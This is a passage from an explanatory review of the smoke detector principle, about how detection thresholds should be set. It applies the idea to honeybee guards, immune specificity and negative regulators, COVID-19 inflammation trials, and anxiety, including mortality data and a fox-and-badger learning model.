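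Hunger probably matters too. Meuthen's snails had as much food as they wanted, and he notes that a marine snail in an earlier study showed signs of risk allocation only when starved. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto add that many laboratory experiments are so short that the animals may not need to eat. In Trimmer's model, an animal that loses nothing by hiding should follow the standard prediction, so experiments on well-fed animals are only weak evidence against the objection. A proper test would have to vary hunger and background risk together, as Meuthen recommends.

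### Guards at the nest entrance

Honeybee guards provide the best evidence for the standard prediction. When nectar is scarce, bees steal honey from other colonies, and persistent robbing can kill a colony. A guard compares each arriving bee's smell with her own colony's and lets the bee in if the two are similar enough. Turning away a nestmate is a false alarm, and letting in a robber is a miss. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published *acceptance threshold models* for decisions like this. They predict that guards become stricter when intruders are more frequent or do more harm.

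Downs and Ratnieks (2000), in *Adaptive shifts in honey bee (Apis mellifera L.) guarding behavior support predictions*, observed guards as nectar went from scarce to plentiful. During the shortage, individual guards accepted 80% of nestmates and 25% of bees from other colonies. By the end, they accepted every bee. This fits Reeve's prediction, but it can't isolate the effect of the base rate, because robbing became both less common and less harmful over the same weeks.

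Another possibility is that the colonies had begun to smell alike because they were all feeding on the same flowers. *Honeybee guards do not use food-derived odors to recognise non-nestmates* tested and rejected this idea using workers transferred between colonies.

*En garde* (Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) is more convincing because the researchers changed the number of robbers within minutes. They put a dish of sugar solution at the entrance of one hive. This prompted its foragers to search the area, including five other hives 1 to 4 metres away. Before and after putting out the dish, the researchers placed bees one at a time at the entrances of those five hives, using 960 bees in total. Within 15 minutes of the dish going out, the guards had become much stricter, accepting 52% of nestmates, down from 74%, and 30% of non-nestmates, down from 59%.

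If the smells follow bell curves of equal spread, these figures give a d′ of about 0.4 before the robbing and 0.6 after, while the threshold moved by about 0.6 standard deviations. Most of the change was therefore in the threshold rather than in the guards' ability to recognise intruders. The guards treated bees from the robbing hive no more harshly than bees from a hive that wasn't robbing. Nectar was scarce throughout, so the harm done by each robber probably changed much less than the number of robbers did.

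Guard bees make the same decision over and over, so repetition alone doesn't reverse the standard prediction. The two cases differ in how caution affects food reserves. The forager in Trimmer's model loses food by being careful and has to face predators again to replace it, whereas a bee colony loses food when its guards are careless. Turning away a robber keeps honey in the hive, and turning away a nestmate wastes at most one forager's load, so more robbers make strictness more valuable without greatly increasing the losses it causes.

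Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, found 361 papers that cited Reeve's models, 45 of which had used them to make a prediction. Results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of these, agreed partly in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. In one exception, parasitised paper wasps were predicted to become stricter towards intruders but instead made more errors of both kinds, perhaps because the parasite interfered with recognition.

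That record is good, but it has little bearing on Trimmer's objection. About three-quarters of the 45 papers tested the same simple guard model, and none tested Reeve's model of an animal that searches repeatedly, such as a male looking for one mate after another. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases where the standard prediction should hold anyway.

### What the objection changes

The objection refutes the claim that more frequent danger should always lower the threshold. It also gives another reason not to infer how much danger an animal expects from its behaviour. Trimmer and colleagues point out that an animal that startles easily may come from a safe place, where startling easily does it little harm. The same caution applies to anxiety in people who live in dangerous surroundings.

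The C/H rule itself still holds. For Trimmer's forager, the only change is that C and H now depend on the future. False alarms also remain normal. With p at 0.1 and 5 units of reserves, H is about 19 times C, and 71% of the animal's flights are false alarms. At p = 0.2 the animal is bolder, but about half of its flights are still false alarms. Nesse's main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the claim that Trimmer and colleagues reject.

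### One decision or many

Two questions show whether someone can treat a problem as a single decision:

1. Does responding use up something that can be regained only by facing the same danger again?
2. Will the danger still be about as common by then?

If the answer to either question is no, the basic rule with fixed costs will usually be good enough, however often the decision comes up. For example, a false alarm from a building's sprinklers may ruin a carpet, but replacing the carpet doesn't expose anyone to more risk of fire. If both answers are yes, C and H have to be estimated again whenever the base rate changes. The threshold should go up if C/(H−C) has grown by a larger factor than the odds of danger, and down if it has grown by a smaller one.

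Whether an animal should vomit up a suspect meal depends on how common toxic food is. If it is rare, the animal can safely replace the meal, so it should vomit even on weak evidence. If much of the food around it is slightly toxic, the next meal will be just as suspect and the animal will be hungrier by then, so it may do better to vomit up only the most toxic meals.

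## Setting immune thresholds when false alarms are expensive

The smoke detector principle assumes that a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed danger. That assumption holds much less well for immune responses than for vomiting or fleeing. An animal that vomits up a harmless meal goes hungry for a while, but one whose immune system mistakes healthy tissue for a pathogen can be crippled or killed, as happens in autoimmune diseases. Alcock and Masters (2021), in *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19*, point out that lipopolysaccharide, the bacterial component that provokes fever, can cause a life-threatening illness like sepsis even when no live bacteria are present.

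These mistakes happen because immune cells recognise pathogens by their molecules, some of which resemble the body's own. Selection is partly responsible for the resemblance, since a pathogen that looks like its host is more likely to escape attack. If a receptor binds more loosely, or a cell activates after fewer of its receptors have bound, the body catches more infections but also attacks more healthy tissue. *Protective microbiomes can limit the evolution of host pathogen defense* describes the same problem with the helpful bacteria that live in and on an animal. Some of them share molecules with harmful bacteria, so an immune system with "total vigilance" would attack them all.

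### A model with four outcomes

Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences*, turn this into a detection problem. They use two terms from epidemiology. *Sensitivity* is the share of infections that the body detects, which is the hit rate. *Specificity* is the share of uninfected cases that it rightly leaves alone, so the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The model links the two through a simple curve, where f is the false-alarm rate:

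hit rate = 1 − exp(−γf)

A higher γ (gamma) means that pathogens look less like the body. Each outcome then has its own death rate. Write A for the death rate when an uninfected body attacks itself, U for the death rate from an undetected infection, and D for the death rate from a detected one, including any damage the immune response does. If p is the risk of infection, the total death rate from infection and self-attack is

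(1−p)Af + pU(1 − hit rate) + pD(hit rate)

In *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history*, Downie, Mayer and colleagues (2021) set γ at 4 and the deadliness of self-attack (A) at 0.1, of an undetected infection (U) at 0.3 and of a detected infection (D) at 0.01. An undetected infection is therefore three times as deadly as self-attack, which is ten times as deadly as a detected infection. Nesse's scheme has no equivalent of this tenfold gap between false alarms and warranted responses, because it assigns a response the same penalty C whether or not danger is present. One possible reason for the gap is that an immune response to a pathogen can stop once the pathogen is gone, whereas an attack on healthy tissue can continue because the tissue remains.

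With these values, attacking is worthwhile when the probability of infection is above A/(A+U−D), or about 26%. The impala in Nesse's 2018 example should run at 1%. The best false-alarm rate is

f = (1/γ) × ln[γp(U−D) / ((1−p)A)]

In one of their scenarios, the infection risk is 0.6 before maturity and 0.2 afterwards. If an animal could set a separate threshold for each stage of life, the best ones would give these results:

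| | Before maturity (p = 0.6) | After maturity (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Infections detected | 94% | 66% |
| False-alarm rate | 71% | 27% |
| False-alarm share | 34% | 62% |
| Death rate from self-attack | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Death rate from undetected infections | 0.010 | 0.021 |

More infection lowers the best threshold here, as the basic rule predicts. In the young animal, even at the best threshold, self-attack causes nearly three times as many deaths as undetected infections do. Raising the threshold would prevent some of those deaths but cause more deaths from infection.

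The percentages are not estimates for any real species, because Downie and colleagues chose the death rates arbitrarily to compare species under identical risks. A γ of 4 describes a rather poor detector, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75, roughly what a d′ of 1 would give. Nobody has measured such a curve for a real immune system, although Downie and colleagues cite evidence that greater reactivity to foreign molecules goes with greater reactivity to the body's own. They suggest measuring how the immune response rises with the dose of a foreign molecule, much as Nesse proposed for fever.

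### One threshold for a whole life

Downie and colleagues assume that an animal has to keep the same threshold throughout its life, so the best threshold is a compromise between the two columns above. They use population growth rate as their measure of fitness and look for the threshold that maximizes it.

The total death rate is linear in p, so the best lifelong threshold is the one that would suit a weighted average of the infection risks at different ages. Each age is weighted by how much survival at that age affects population growth. The early years have more weight in a fast-breeding population.

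In the model, a birth rate of 0.27 is just enough to keep the population steady when animals mature in their third year and then breed at a constant rate.

| Infection risk | Young per adult each year | Weighted average risk | Infections detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at maturity | 0.27 | 0.32 | 82% | 43% |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at maturity | 1 | 0.41 | 87% | 52% |
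| Rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at maturity | 0.27 | 0.48 | 91% | 59% |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at maturity | 1 | 0.40 | 87% | 51% |

Faster breeding favours a lower threshold when infection is mostly a danger to the young, and a higher one when it is mostly a danger to adults, as sexually transmitted infections are. One sentence in the paper's results states the effect of breeding rate backwards, but the paper's statistical analysis and discussion agree with the table. If infection risk is the same at every age, breeding rate makes no difference, because every weighted average of the risk across ages is then the same.

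The same reversal appeared when Downie and colleagues used 298 sets of birth and death rates from 129 species of chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. An increase of one standard deviation in reproductive rate lowered the best specificity by 0.042 when the risk fell from 0.45 to 0.2 at maturity, and raised it by 0.041 when the risk rose from 0.2 to 0.45. Age at maturity also had opposite effects in the two cases, but these disappeared when the risk changed gradually over life instead of all at once.

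Downie and colleagues think this could explain why studies comparing lifespan with immune defence across species have disagreed. It could, but the effects are small, and the team did not compare any prediction with a measured threshold. It is safer to conclude that we can't tell from an animal's lifespan or breeding rate alone how sensitive its immune system should be.

Metcalf and Graham apply the model to differences between the sexes. Women get fewer infections of many kinds than men and make more antibodies after vaccination, but they are much more vulnerable to autoimmune disease. One would expect this pattern if women had the lower threshold. The model produces it if the sex that invests more in its young also faces more infection, or more dangerous infection, while breeding. Mothers who pass antibodies to their young may also benefit from detecting more pathogens. In the model, the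 pattern can't be explained by males putting fewer resources into immunity alone, even if they gain more from competing for mates. A male that saves resources by mounting weaker responses should become more sensitive, since each false alarm then does less damage.

### Stopping a response soon after it starts

The body can reduce the harm a false alarm does, for example by responding more weakly, instead of raising its threshold and missing more infections.

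Frank and Schmid-Hempel (2019), in *Evolution of negative immune regulators*, argue that immune systems have so many *negative regulators*, molecules that weaken or stop a response, because an infection can grow quickly and the body has to react before it has good evidence. Negative regulators act more slowly and can use more accurate information. For example, many animal cells carry a sensor called cGAS that detects double-stranded DNA. Viral DNA triggers it, but the cell's own DNA can too, and several negative regulators restrain the reaction.

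In the model, such a brake could halve the combined death rate from infection and self-attack. Suppose an adult has an infection risk of 0.2, and negative regulators stop false alarms early enough to reduce A from 0.1 to 0.03 without weakening responses to real infections. The best threshold falls, so the body detects 90% of infections instead of 66%. The false-alarm rate rises from 27% to 57%, but the combined death rate falls from 0.043 to 0.022. An immune system with good brakes should therefore have more false alarms than one without them, and a physician who counted only false alarms would wrongly judge it the worse system.

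*The role of uncertainty and negative feedback loops* (Asgari, Stewart and Meisel, 2024) models three negative feedback loops found in the fruit fly's immune system. When fragments of bacterial cell wall bind to receptors in a fly's gut, its cells start making antibacterial proteins. The same signal also activates the feedback loops, which limit the response. One clears the cell-wall fragments, another removes receptors from the cell surface, and the third blocks the genes for the antibacterial proteins.

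The researchers simulated flies wandering across a grid with bacterial colonies, and compared this triggered defence with a constant one that makes antibacterial proteins all the time. The triggered defence usually did better where bacteria were patchy and not too common, because the constant defence wasted protein between patches and made too little inside them. Flies that moved among several environments often did better with the triggered defence, even when the constant defence was better in each environment alone.

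In the model, flies facing slow-growing bacteria did better with more of the two brakes that reduce the incoming signal, while flies facing fast-growing bacteria did better with less of those two and a strong brake on the genes. These results depend on how the model scores fitness. The main analysis treats a unit of immune protein as just as harmful as a unit of bacteria. The results are a reason to look for such differences between species, but they are not yet evidence that the differences exist.

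Brakes also give the immune system new ways to fail. Frank and Schmid-Hempel expect people to inherit differences in both triggers and brakes, so that some have a strong trigger and a weak brake. They suggest that such mismatches contribute to immune diseases, and note that the cGAS system can cause autoimmunity despite its many regulators. Pathogens can also exploit brakes, as the single-celled parasite *Leishmania* does when it uses one to suppress the signals that would start inflammation.

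### Responding with only some of the cells

The immune system can also limit the damage from a mistake by responding with only some of its cells. T cells, which direct much of the immune response, have receptors that bind to protein fragments displayed by other cells. Strong binding usually means that the fragment came from a pathogen, because the thymus destroys most T cells that bind strongly to the body's own fragments. Weaker binding is ambiguous, and in response to it some T cells activate while others don't, even when the signal is equally strong.

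A single T cell acting alone does best with a sharp threshold, and any randomness in its response makes it do worse. Govern and Chakraborty (2013), in *Stochastic Responses May Allow Genetically Diverse Cell Populations to Optimize Performance*, explain why this need not be true of a whole population of T cells. If all the cells share one sharp threshold, none will respond to an infection whose signals fall just below it. Lowering the threshold for every cell would stop that infection, but the whole population would then also attack any healthy tissue that gives off signals of the same strength.

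If only a fraction of the T cells activate in the doubtful range, the body makes a limited response to both foreign and self antigens. This compromise works well when the first few cells to respond provide much of the protection and the body can tolerate a small attack on itself. The body's overall response is graded even though each T cell's activation is all-or-none. A graded response can start on weaker evidence, for the same reasons as fever.

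Govern and Chakraborty tested this with six invented infections, the rarest of which had the weakest signals. Partial activation did better than any single sharp threshold. They also found a rule without randomness that did equally well, but it had to switch between "always activate" and "never activate" several times as the signal grew stronger. A cell would need a complicated signalling network to follow that rule. Randomness may therefore be a simple way for T cells to get nearly the same result, although the model can't show that selection favoured it for this reason.

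### Looking for damage as well as microbes

The body can't tell dangerous microbes from harmless ones using only the receptors that detect common microbial molecules, because harmless species have those molecules too. Willmann and Moita (2025), in *Biological and clinical implications of a model of surveillance immunity*, propose that the body also monitors its own condition. A pathogen damages membranes, uses up nutrients and disturbs the chemistry of cells, whereas harmless bacteria mostly don't. Detecting a microbe and a disturbance together is therefore much better evidence of danger than detecting either alone.

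Their best example is the inflammasome, a cluster of proteins inside cells that helps to start inflammation. It needs two signals. Microbial molecules can provide one, by causing the cell to prepare the necessary proteins. The other is often a loss of potassium, which happens when a bacterial toxin, such as one made by *Staphylococcus aureus*, punches holes in the cell's membrane.

Requiring both signals, as in two-stage medical screening, misses more infections but greatly reduces false alarms. If each signal appears in 20% of harmless encounters, independently of the other, both appear in only 4%. Waiting for damage also means tolerating some of it. The method is therefore most useful where microbes are always present and a little damage does no lasting harm, as on skin or in the gut.

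Plant roots are another such place. Zhou, Emonet and colleagues (2020), in *Co-incidence of Damage and Microbial Patterns Controls Localized Immune Responses in Roots*, found that the mature outer cells of thale cress roots have few receptors for microbial molecules and don't respond to them. When the researchers destroyed a few cells with a laser, the neighbouring cells made more receptors and began to respond. The laser caused damage without a pathogen, so the experiment separates the effect of damage from the other effects of infection.

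The damaged roots also responded to beneficial bacteria they would normally have ignored. Requiring two signals evidently doesn't always prevent a false alarm when an ordinary injury happens near harmless microbes, though a plant may have good reason to keep even friendly bacteria out of a wound.

Willmann and Moita think that one of the two signals can sometimes be enough. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* lacks the usual receptors for microbial molecules but still defends itself effectively, partly by detecting disruption to its own cells. Severe disruption may also start inflammation in other animals. How the body combines the two signals is still largely unknown, and the inflammasome is one of only a few candidate mechanisms.

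### When pathogens imitate the body

Pathogens can evolve to imitate the host's own tissue, which reduces d′, the measure of how well the immune system can tell the two apart. When d′ is very low, the best policy is to attack almost everything or almost nothing.

Lang, Germerodt and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular crypsis by pathogenic fungi using human factor H*, modelled a real case of imitation. Human blood contains a protein that, once activated, is called C3b. It sticks to any cell it meets and marks that cell for destruction. C3b on a surface causes more C3b to form there, so a few molecules can quickly become a thick coat. The body's own cells escape because they collect another blood protein, factor H, which stops the process. The fungus *Candida albicans* also collects factor H, and so exploits a brake on the immune response, as Frank and Schmid-Hempel would predict.

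In one version of the model, the host and the fungus both evolve until their cells are almost equally good at collecting factor H and the host can no longer tell them apart. The host then attacks all cells if killing a fungal cell helps it more than losing one of its own hurts it, and far fewer if not. Perfect imitation would make factor H useless to the host, but real bodies rely on it, so something must limit how closely the fungus can imitate host cells.

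A second version, which simulates the chemistry of the blood, suggests that the limit is the number of fungal cells:

| *Candida* cells in the blood | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1 for every 10 red blood cells | C3b coats the fungus much more heavily than red cells, so the disguise fails |
| Between that level and nearly as many as red cells | Both carry little C3b, so the disguise works |
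| As many as red cells, or more | The two become inseparable, and the best threshold attacks most cells of both kinds |

The disguise fails when there are few fungal cells, because there is enough of the protein C3b is made from to coat each cell faster than factor H can remove the coat. With more fungal cells, that protein runs short, and the coat builds up slowly enough for factor H to clear it. At very high numbers, the fungus also uses up factor H that red cells need. For comparison, Lang and colleagues simulated *Escherichia coli* as a bacterium that can't collect factor H. In the simulation, the body could still distinguish the bacteria from red cells when the bacteria outnumbered them by thousands to one.

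An older experiment on dogs partly supports the model. When researchers infused *Candida* into a vein leading to the liver, the dogs cleared the fungus before it spread further as long as the infusion contained fewer than about 10^11 cells per litre. At higher concentrations, the fungus appeared throughout the blood. The change was more gradual than in the model, and clearance did not improve again at very high concentrations, although the model predicted that it would.

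The prediction of widespread self-attack deserves less confidence. In the model, red cells end up with as much C3b as the fungus normally has only when there are about 3 × 10^14 fungal cells per litre. If each fungal cell is 5 micrometres across, that many would fill about 20 litres, so the bloodstream as a whole could not reach this density. Milder self-attack might still happen in a small area around a dense growth of fungus.

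Some pathogens imitate their host, which gives the body another reason to look for damage. A fungus can cover itself in human proteins, but it still has to feed and multiply, and Willmann and Moita argue that a pathogen can't do this without disturbing its host.

### Whether inflammation is cheap

Alcock and Masters quote a claim by Nesse and Schulkin that inflammation does relatively little harm compared with the catastrophe that too weak a response to infection could bring. In the model of Downie and colleagues this is true by a wide margin, since a detected infection has a death rate of 0.01 and an undetected one 0.3. But the claim compares a hit with a miss and leaves out false alarms. In the same model, self-attack in an uninfected body has a death rate of 0.1, a third of that from an undetected infection. These values are assumptions, but the distinction between a hit and a false alarm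 matters whatever the true values are, because the smoke detector principle depends on the harm done by false alarms.

A response to a real infection can also be too strong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many physicians thought that patients were dying from a "cytokine storm", an excessive release of the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. Alcock and Masters argue that truly excessive responses should be rare, because selection can easily reduce a response that harms the body, and a pathogen can't evolve a countermeasure to that reduction as it can to a new defense. They add that people with strong immune systems generally survived COVID-19 better than those with weak ones.

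Alcock and Masters also point to decades of disappointing drug trials. If excessive inflammation were killing patients with sepsis, drugs that block inflammatory signals should save lives. Most did not, and in a 1996 trial more patients died on one such drug than on a placebo. In COVID-19, the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator but not among those who were less ill. Alcock and Masters gave more weight to five trials of tocilizumab, which blocks the signalling protein interleukin-6. None of these trials had found fewer deaths after about a month.

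Later trials weakened that part of their case. *Efficacy and safety of IL-6 inhibitors in patients with COVID-19 pneumonia* combined 15 randomised trials of tocilizumab and a similar drug, with 9,320 patients. Of the patients who received one of the drugs, 24.4% died, compared with 28.3% of those who did not, and the pooled estimate was a 10% reduction in the risk of dying. The World Health Organization now recommends both drugs alongside steroids for hospital patients who need oxygen, according to *Association between tocilizumab, sarilumab and all-cause mortality at 28 days*.

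*Immunomonitoring of Monocyte and Neutrophil Function in Critically Ill Patients* describes a pooled analysis of nine tocilizumab trials, four of which had more deaths on the drug. The two trials with the most weight in the average both favoured the drug, and the one with the sickest patients showed the most benefit. The immune response therefore seems to have overshot in some severely ill patients, but a 10% reduction doesn't suggest that this caused most of the deaths.

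The earlier failures are also weaker evidence than they look. A drug can fail because physicians gave it too late, because it blocked the wrong signal, or because it helped some patients and harmed others. All these patients had a real infection, so the trials test whether the response was too strong and don't measure false alarms. The answer can also differ between the first week of an illness and the third. A slow early response may even cause an excessive one later, if the virus multiplies unchecked and the body then reacts to a much larger infection.

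Alcock and Masters accept that immune responses can overshoot in circumstances where selection has had little chance to shape them. When physicians treat syphilis with penicillin, the dying bacteria suddenly expose previously hidden molecules, and the immune reaction can be fatal. A virus that recently moved from bats to people may be another case. In 2020, some children became dangerously ill with inflammation after their bodies had largely cleared the coronavirus. The argument that selection would have removed a harmful response applies only to infections that our ancestors met often enough for selection to act.

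## Telling normal false alarms from disorder in anxiety and panic

An unnecessary panic attack does far less damage to the body than an unnecessary immune attack, so the smoke detector principle ought to fit anxiety better than it fits inflammation. But about 15% of people have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives, according to estimates cited in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016). These disorders often begin before or during the years when people raise children, and can stop people from working or leaving the house, so it would be a mistake to treat all of this anxiety as normal false alarms.

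### Anxiety as a defence

Marks and Nesse argue that general anxiety makes an animal watchful when it can't identify the threat, and that more specialised kinds of anxiety, each suited to one sort of danger, have partly separated from it. People freeze at heights, where running could make them fall. Some faint at the sight of blood, which may reduce bleeding from a wound and discourage a predator from attacking again. People who face disapproval from their own group tend to submit. Agoraphobia, the fear of public places and of being far from home, resembles the wariness of territorial animals outside their home range.

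On this view, a panic attack is a flight response without a predator. The heart speeds up, and blood moves from the skin and gut to the muscles. The liver releases glucose, fast breathing brings in oxygen, and adrenaline helps blood clot. Sweat cools the body and makes it slippery. The sense of imminent doom keeps people from delaying their escape.

It is easy to think of a use for almost any symptom you already know about, so the good fit is only modest evidence. Marks made a better case about the fear of strangers, which appears in infants worldwide at about six months. He reasoned that strangers must have been a real danger to infants, looked for evidence, and found that infanticide by strangers is common in primates. Marks and Nesse also listed falsifiable predictions, for example that people who fear animals are more inclined to run and less inclined to freeze than people who fear heights.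 Nobody had tested these predictions when Marks and Nesse wrote in 1994.

If anxiety is a defence with a low threshold, healthy people should have many useless episodes of it. They do, and many people have an occasional panic attack without ever developing a disorder. But this is weak support, since badly set thresholds would also produce useless episodes.

The theory also predicts that too little anxiety is harmful, and this is a better test. Marks and Nesse call the condition "hypophobia" and note that people who have it don't seek psychiatric help for it. Their examples come from islands without predators, where many species lost the tendency to flee and often died out quickly when people arrived and brought predators.

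### Deaths among people with little anxiety

Researchers in Britain have followed a large sample of people born in one week of March 1946. When the children were 13, their teachers rated each one as not at all anxious, somewhat anxious or very anxious. Ristvedt (2024), in *The risks of unconcern*, gives the number who had died in accidents by the age of 25:

| Teacher's rating at 13 | Boys | Girls |
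|---|---|---|
| Not at all anxious | 15 of 1,249 | 1 of 973 |
| Somewhat or very anxious | 1 of 870 | 1 of 978 |

For both sexes together, the calm children were 5.9 times as likely to die in an accident, but this estimate is based on 18 deaths, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 25.5. The teachers' ratings from two years later gave a ratio of only 1.8.

The rates of non-fatal accidents also suggest that 5.9 is too high. Calm boys had 11.6 accidents needing hospital treatment per 100 boys per year, compared with 10.3 for anxious boys, and there was no clear difference among girls. It would be strange if calm boys had over ten times as many fatal accidents but only an eighth more of the serious ones they survived. Either their accidents were unusually dangerous, or chance has exaggerated the difference in deaths. Low anxiety probably does make young men more likely to die in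 accidents, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

The advantage of being anxious did not last. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that after the age of 25 the more anxious members of the group had higher death rates, because more of them died of illness. A death at 20 usually matters much more for natural selection than one at 60, so a threshold that is good for reproduction could still shorten the average life.

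Studies of older adults give mixed results. Mykletun, Bjerkeset and colleagues (2009), in *Levels of anxiety and depression as predictors of mortality*, followed 61,349 Norwegians for an average of 4.4 years and divided them into four groups by anxiety score. After adjusting for age, sex, illness, habits and social position, they found the fewest deaths in the second most anxious group. Compared with that group, the odds of dying were 27% higher in the least anxious group and 7% higher in the most anxious, though the 7% could easily be chance. When they adjusted only for age and sex, the order reversed, with odds 14% higher in the least anxious group and 25% higher in the most anxious.

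Adjustment matters even more in *When Is Higher Neuroticism Protective Against Death?* (Gale, Čukić and colleagues, 2017), which followed 321,456 British adults aged 37 to 73 for about six years. Neuroticism is the tendency to experience negative emotions, including anxiety. Each one-standard-deviation increase in neuroticism was associated with a 6% higher death rate, but with an 8% lower death rate after the researchers adjusted for self-rated health and many other factors.

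This reversal may not mean that neuroticism protects anyone, because people high in neuroticism rate their health as worse. A calm person who reports poor health is therefore probably sicker than a worrier who reports the same, and comparing the two would make worrying look protective even if it had no effect. One result from Gale and colleagues mostly avoids this problem. They separated a tendency to worry and feel hurt from neuroticism in general, and found that people who scored higher on that tendency had a lower death rate even before adjusting for self-rated health.

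Worriers may live longer because they see a doctor sooner. Ristvedt and colleagues asked 69 patients with rectal cancer how long they had taken to suspect that their symptoms were serious. They divided the patients into thirds by how inclined they were to avoid harm. The least inclined group took a median of 30 weeks, and the other two groups took 9 and 12. In a later study that included colon cancer, men with low anxiety took 17 weeks and other men took 2. Women showed the opposite pattern. The more anxious women took 26 weeks and the less anxious took 9, possibly because anxious women put vague symptoms down to stress. Patients in both studies reported their anxiety after their diagnosis, so the illness could have affected their answers.

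Anxiety severe enough to be diagnosed shows little sign of protecting people. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality in social anxiety disorder* (Fernández de la Cruz, Isomura and colleagues, 2026) compared 57,360 Swedes who had this diagnosis with ten times as many who did not. Those with the disorder had a death rate 2.24 times as high, and their rate of unnatural deaths, mainly suicides and accidents, was 4.18 times as high. When they were compared with their unaffected siblings, the ratios fell to 1.40 and 1.71, so family background explains part of the difference. Alcohol and drug problems explain another part. In a 19-year Canadian study, *Lifetime experience of multiple common mental disorders and 19-year mortality*, people who had ever had panic disorder were 2.34 times as likely to die, while generalised anxiety did not predict death. *Personality and mortality risk* (2025), a meta-analysis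 of 569,859 people across the whole range of personality, found that higher neuroticism predicted earlier death.

These results don't refute Marks and Nesse, who expect harm from too much anxiety as well as from too little. If social anxiety evolved to prevent rejection, there is no particular reason to expect it to prevent car crashes. But the evidence for harm from too little anxiety is strongest for accidents among young men and fairly weak elsewhere. Even clear evidence of such harm would show only that anxiety is useful, not that the best threshold produces many false alarms.

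### Anxiety during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers study anxiety about a real danger. Salali, Uysal and Bevan (2021), in *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic*, surveyed 1,088 people in the UK and 3,935 in Turkey in April and May 2020. People who worried more about the pandemic reported taking more precautions, such as staying at home and washing their hands. The correlation was about 0.2 in both countries, and pandemic anxiety accounted for 4 to 5% of the variation in precautions. General anxiety was more weakly correlated with precautions, which fits the idea that particular kinds of anxiety suit particular threats.

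Salali and colleagues conclude that anxiety can help to reduce the risk of infection, but they did not measure infections or deaths, and they acknowledge that they can't be certain the relationship is causal. The survey also asked people how anxious they were when they answered, but how they had behaved at the start of the epidemic, so the reported anxiety came after the behaviour it was supposed to explain. One of the anxiety questions was about feeling stressed when leaving the house, which overlaps with staying at home.

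### How experience moves the threshold

An animal learns from experience how common a danger is and how reliable its cues are. Nesse describes how defences adjust through habituation to cues that no harm follows, and through *sensitisation*, in which each narrow escape makes the response easier to trigger. When danger is common, a lower threshold is often best for an animal that can go without food while it hides, but it was not best for Trimmer's hungry forager.

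Animals also learn some fears more readily than others. Marks and Nesse describe experiments with rhesus monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes. The monkeys acquire a lasting fear of snakes after seeing another monkey react fearfully to one a few times, but they do not learn to fear flowers in the same way. This bias lets monkeys learn to fear snakes without first being bitten.

Nesse suggests that panic disorder is sensitisation gone wrong. After a panic attack, people react as though they had met a real predator. They become more cautious and more prone to further attacks, each of which lowers the threshold for panic further. Many develop agoraphobia. Modern life allows them to stay at home for weeks, and when they finally go out, even a slight cue can start another attack.

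This could happen quickly. Suppose that danger and noise follow bell curves with a d′ of 2, and that 1% of harmless cues cause an attack. Suppose also that the danger stays the same, but the person's threshold shifts after each attack as though the odds of danger had doubled. The share of harmless cues that cause an attack would then rise to 2.4% after one attack, 5% after two and 10% after three.

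In this loop, the system mistakenly treats its own alarm as evidence of danger. Flight makes this mistake easy, because an impala that bolts never finds out what was behind the bush and so can't easily tell a false alarm from a successful escape. If the proposal is right, something must usually stop the loop, since most people who have one panic attack don't develop panic disorder. Habituation might stop it in people who carry on as normal. Nesse gives no measurements of how far a single attack lowers the threshold, so it is hard to say whether attacks cause further attacks or some people are simply prone to them.

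### How a good learner can become too anxious

Meacham and Bergstrom show that excessive anxiety can develop even when the learning system works as well as possible. In their example, a fox comes across burrows one at a time, each containing either a rabbit or a badger. The fox gains 1 unit if it finds a rabbit and loses 1 unit if a badger injures it. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three-quarters in a bad one. The fox starts out treating the two environments as equally likely, and it has a 5% chance of dying from other causes before each new burrow. If it walks past a burrow, it neither gains nor loses anything, and it learns nothing about the environment.

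In this model, each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger, the fox should be 75% sure of this. Digging again loses a quarter of a unit on average, but the fox should still dig, because discovering that the environment is good would let it catch many rabbits later. Once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, it is 90% sure that the environment is bad. The information is then no longer worth the risk, so the fox never digs again.

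Some foxes in the good environment reach this point through bad luck. The chance that the badgers a fox has found there ever outnumber the rabbits by one is 1 in 3, and the chance that they then get two ahead is again 1 in 3, so 1 fox in 9 gives up on burrows that are mostly safe. This matches the 11.1% that Meacham and Bergstrom report after 20 burrows. In the bad environment, only 0.2% of foxes wrongly believe they are in the good one. This error is rarer because a fox that is too hopeful keeps digging and soon finds more badgers, while a fox that is too fearful stops digging and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

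A more optimistic rule would trap fewer foxes but would do worse overall. If foxes gave up only when they were three badgers ahead, 1 in 27 would become trapped in the good environment, but foxes in the bad environment would suffer more injuries before they stopped. Averaged over both environments, a fox's expected lifetime gain would fall from 3.67 to 3.61 units, so selection would favour the rule that traps more foxes.

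Meacham and Bergstrom then let the fox listen at the burrow first, which turns the problem into one of setting a threshold. Badgers are now in 20% of burrows in both environments, and a badger does 19 units of harm. Rabbits are equally quiet everywhere, but badgers are much louder than rabbits in the good environment and only a little louder in the bad one. A fox that knew where it was could use the criterion formula for bell curves of equal spread, with these results:

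| | Good environment (d′ = 4) | Bad environment (d′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness above which the fox should leave | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Rabbits it abandons | 5% | 41% |
| Badgers it digs up | 0.8% | 4% |

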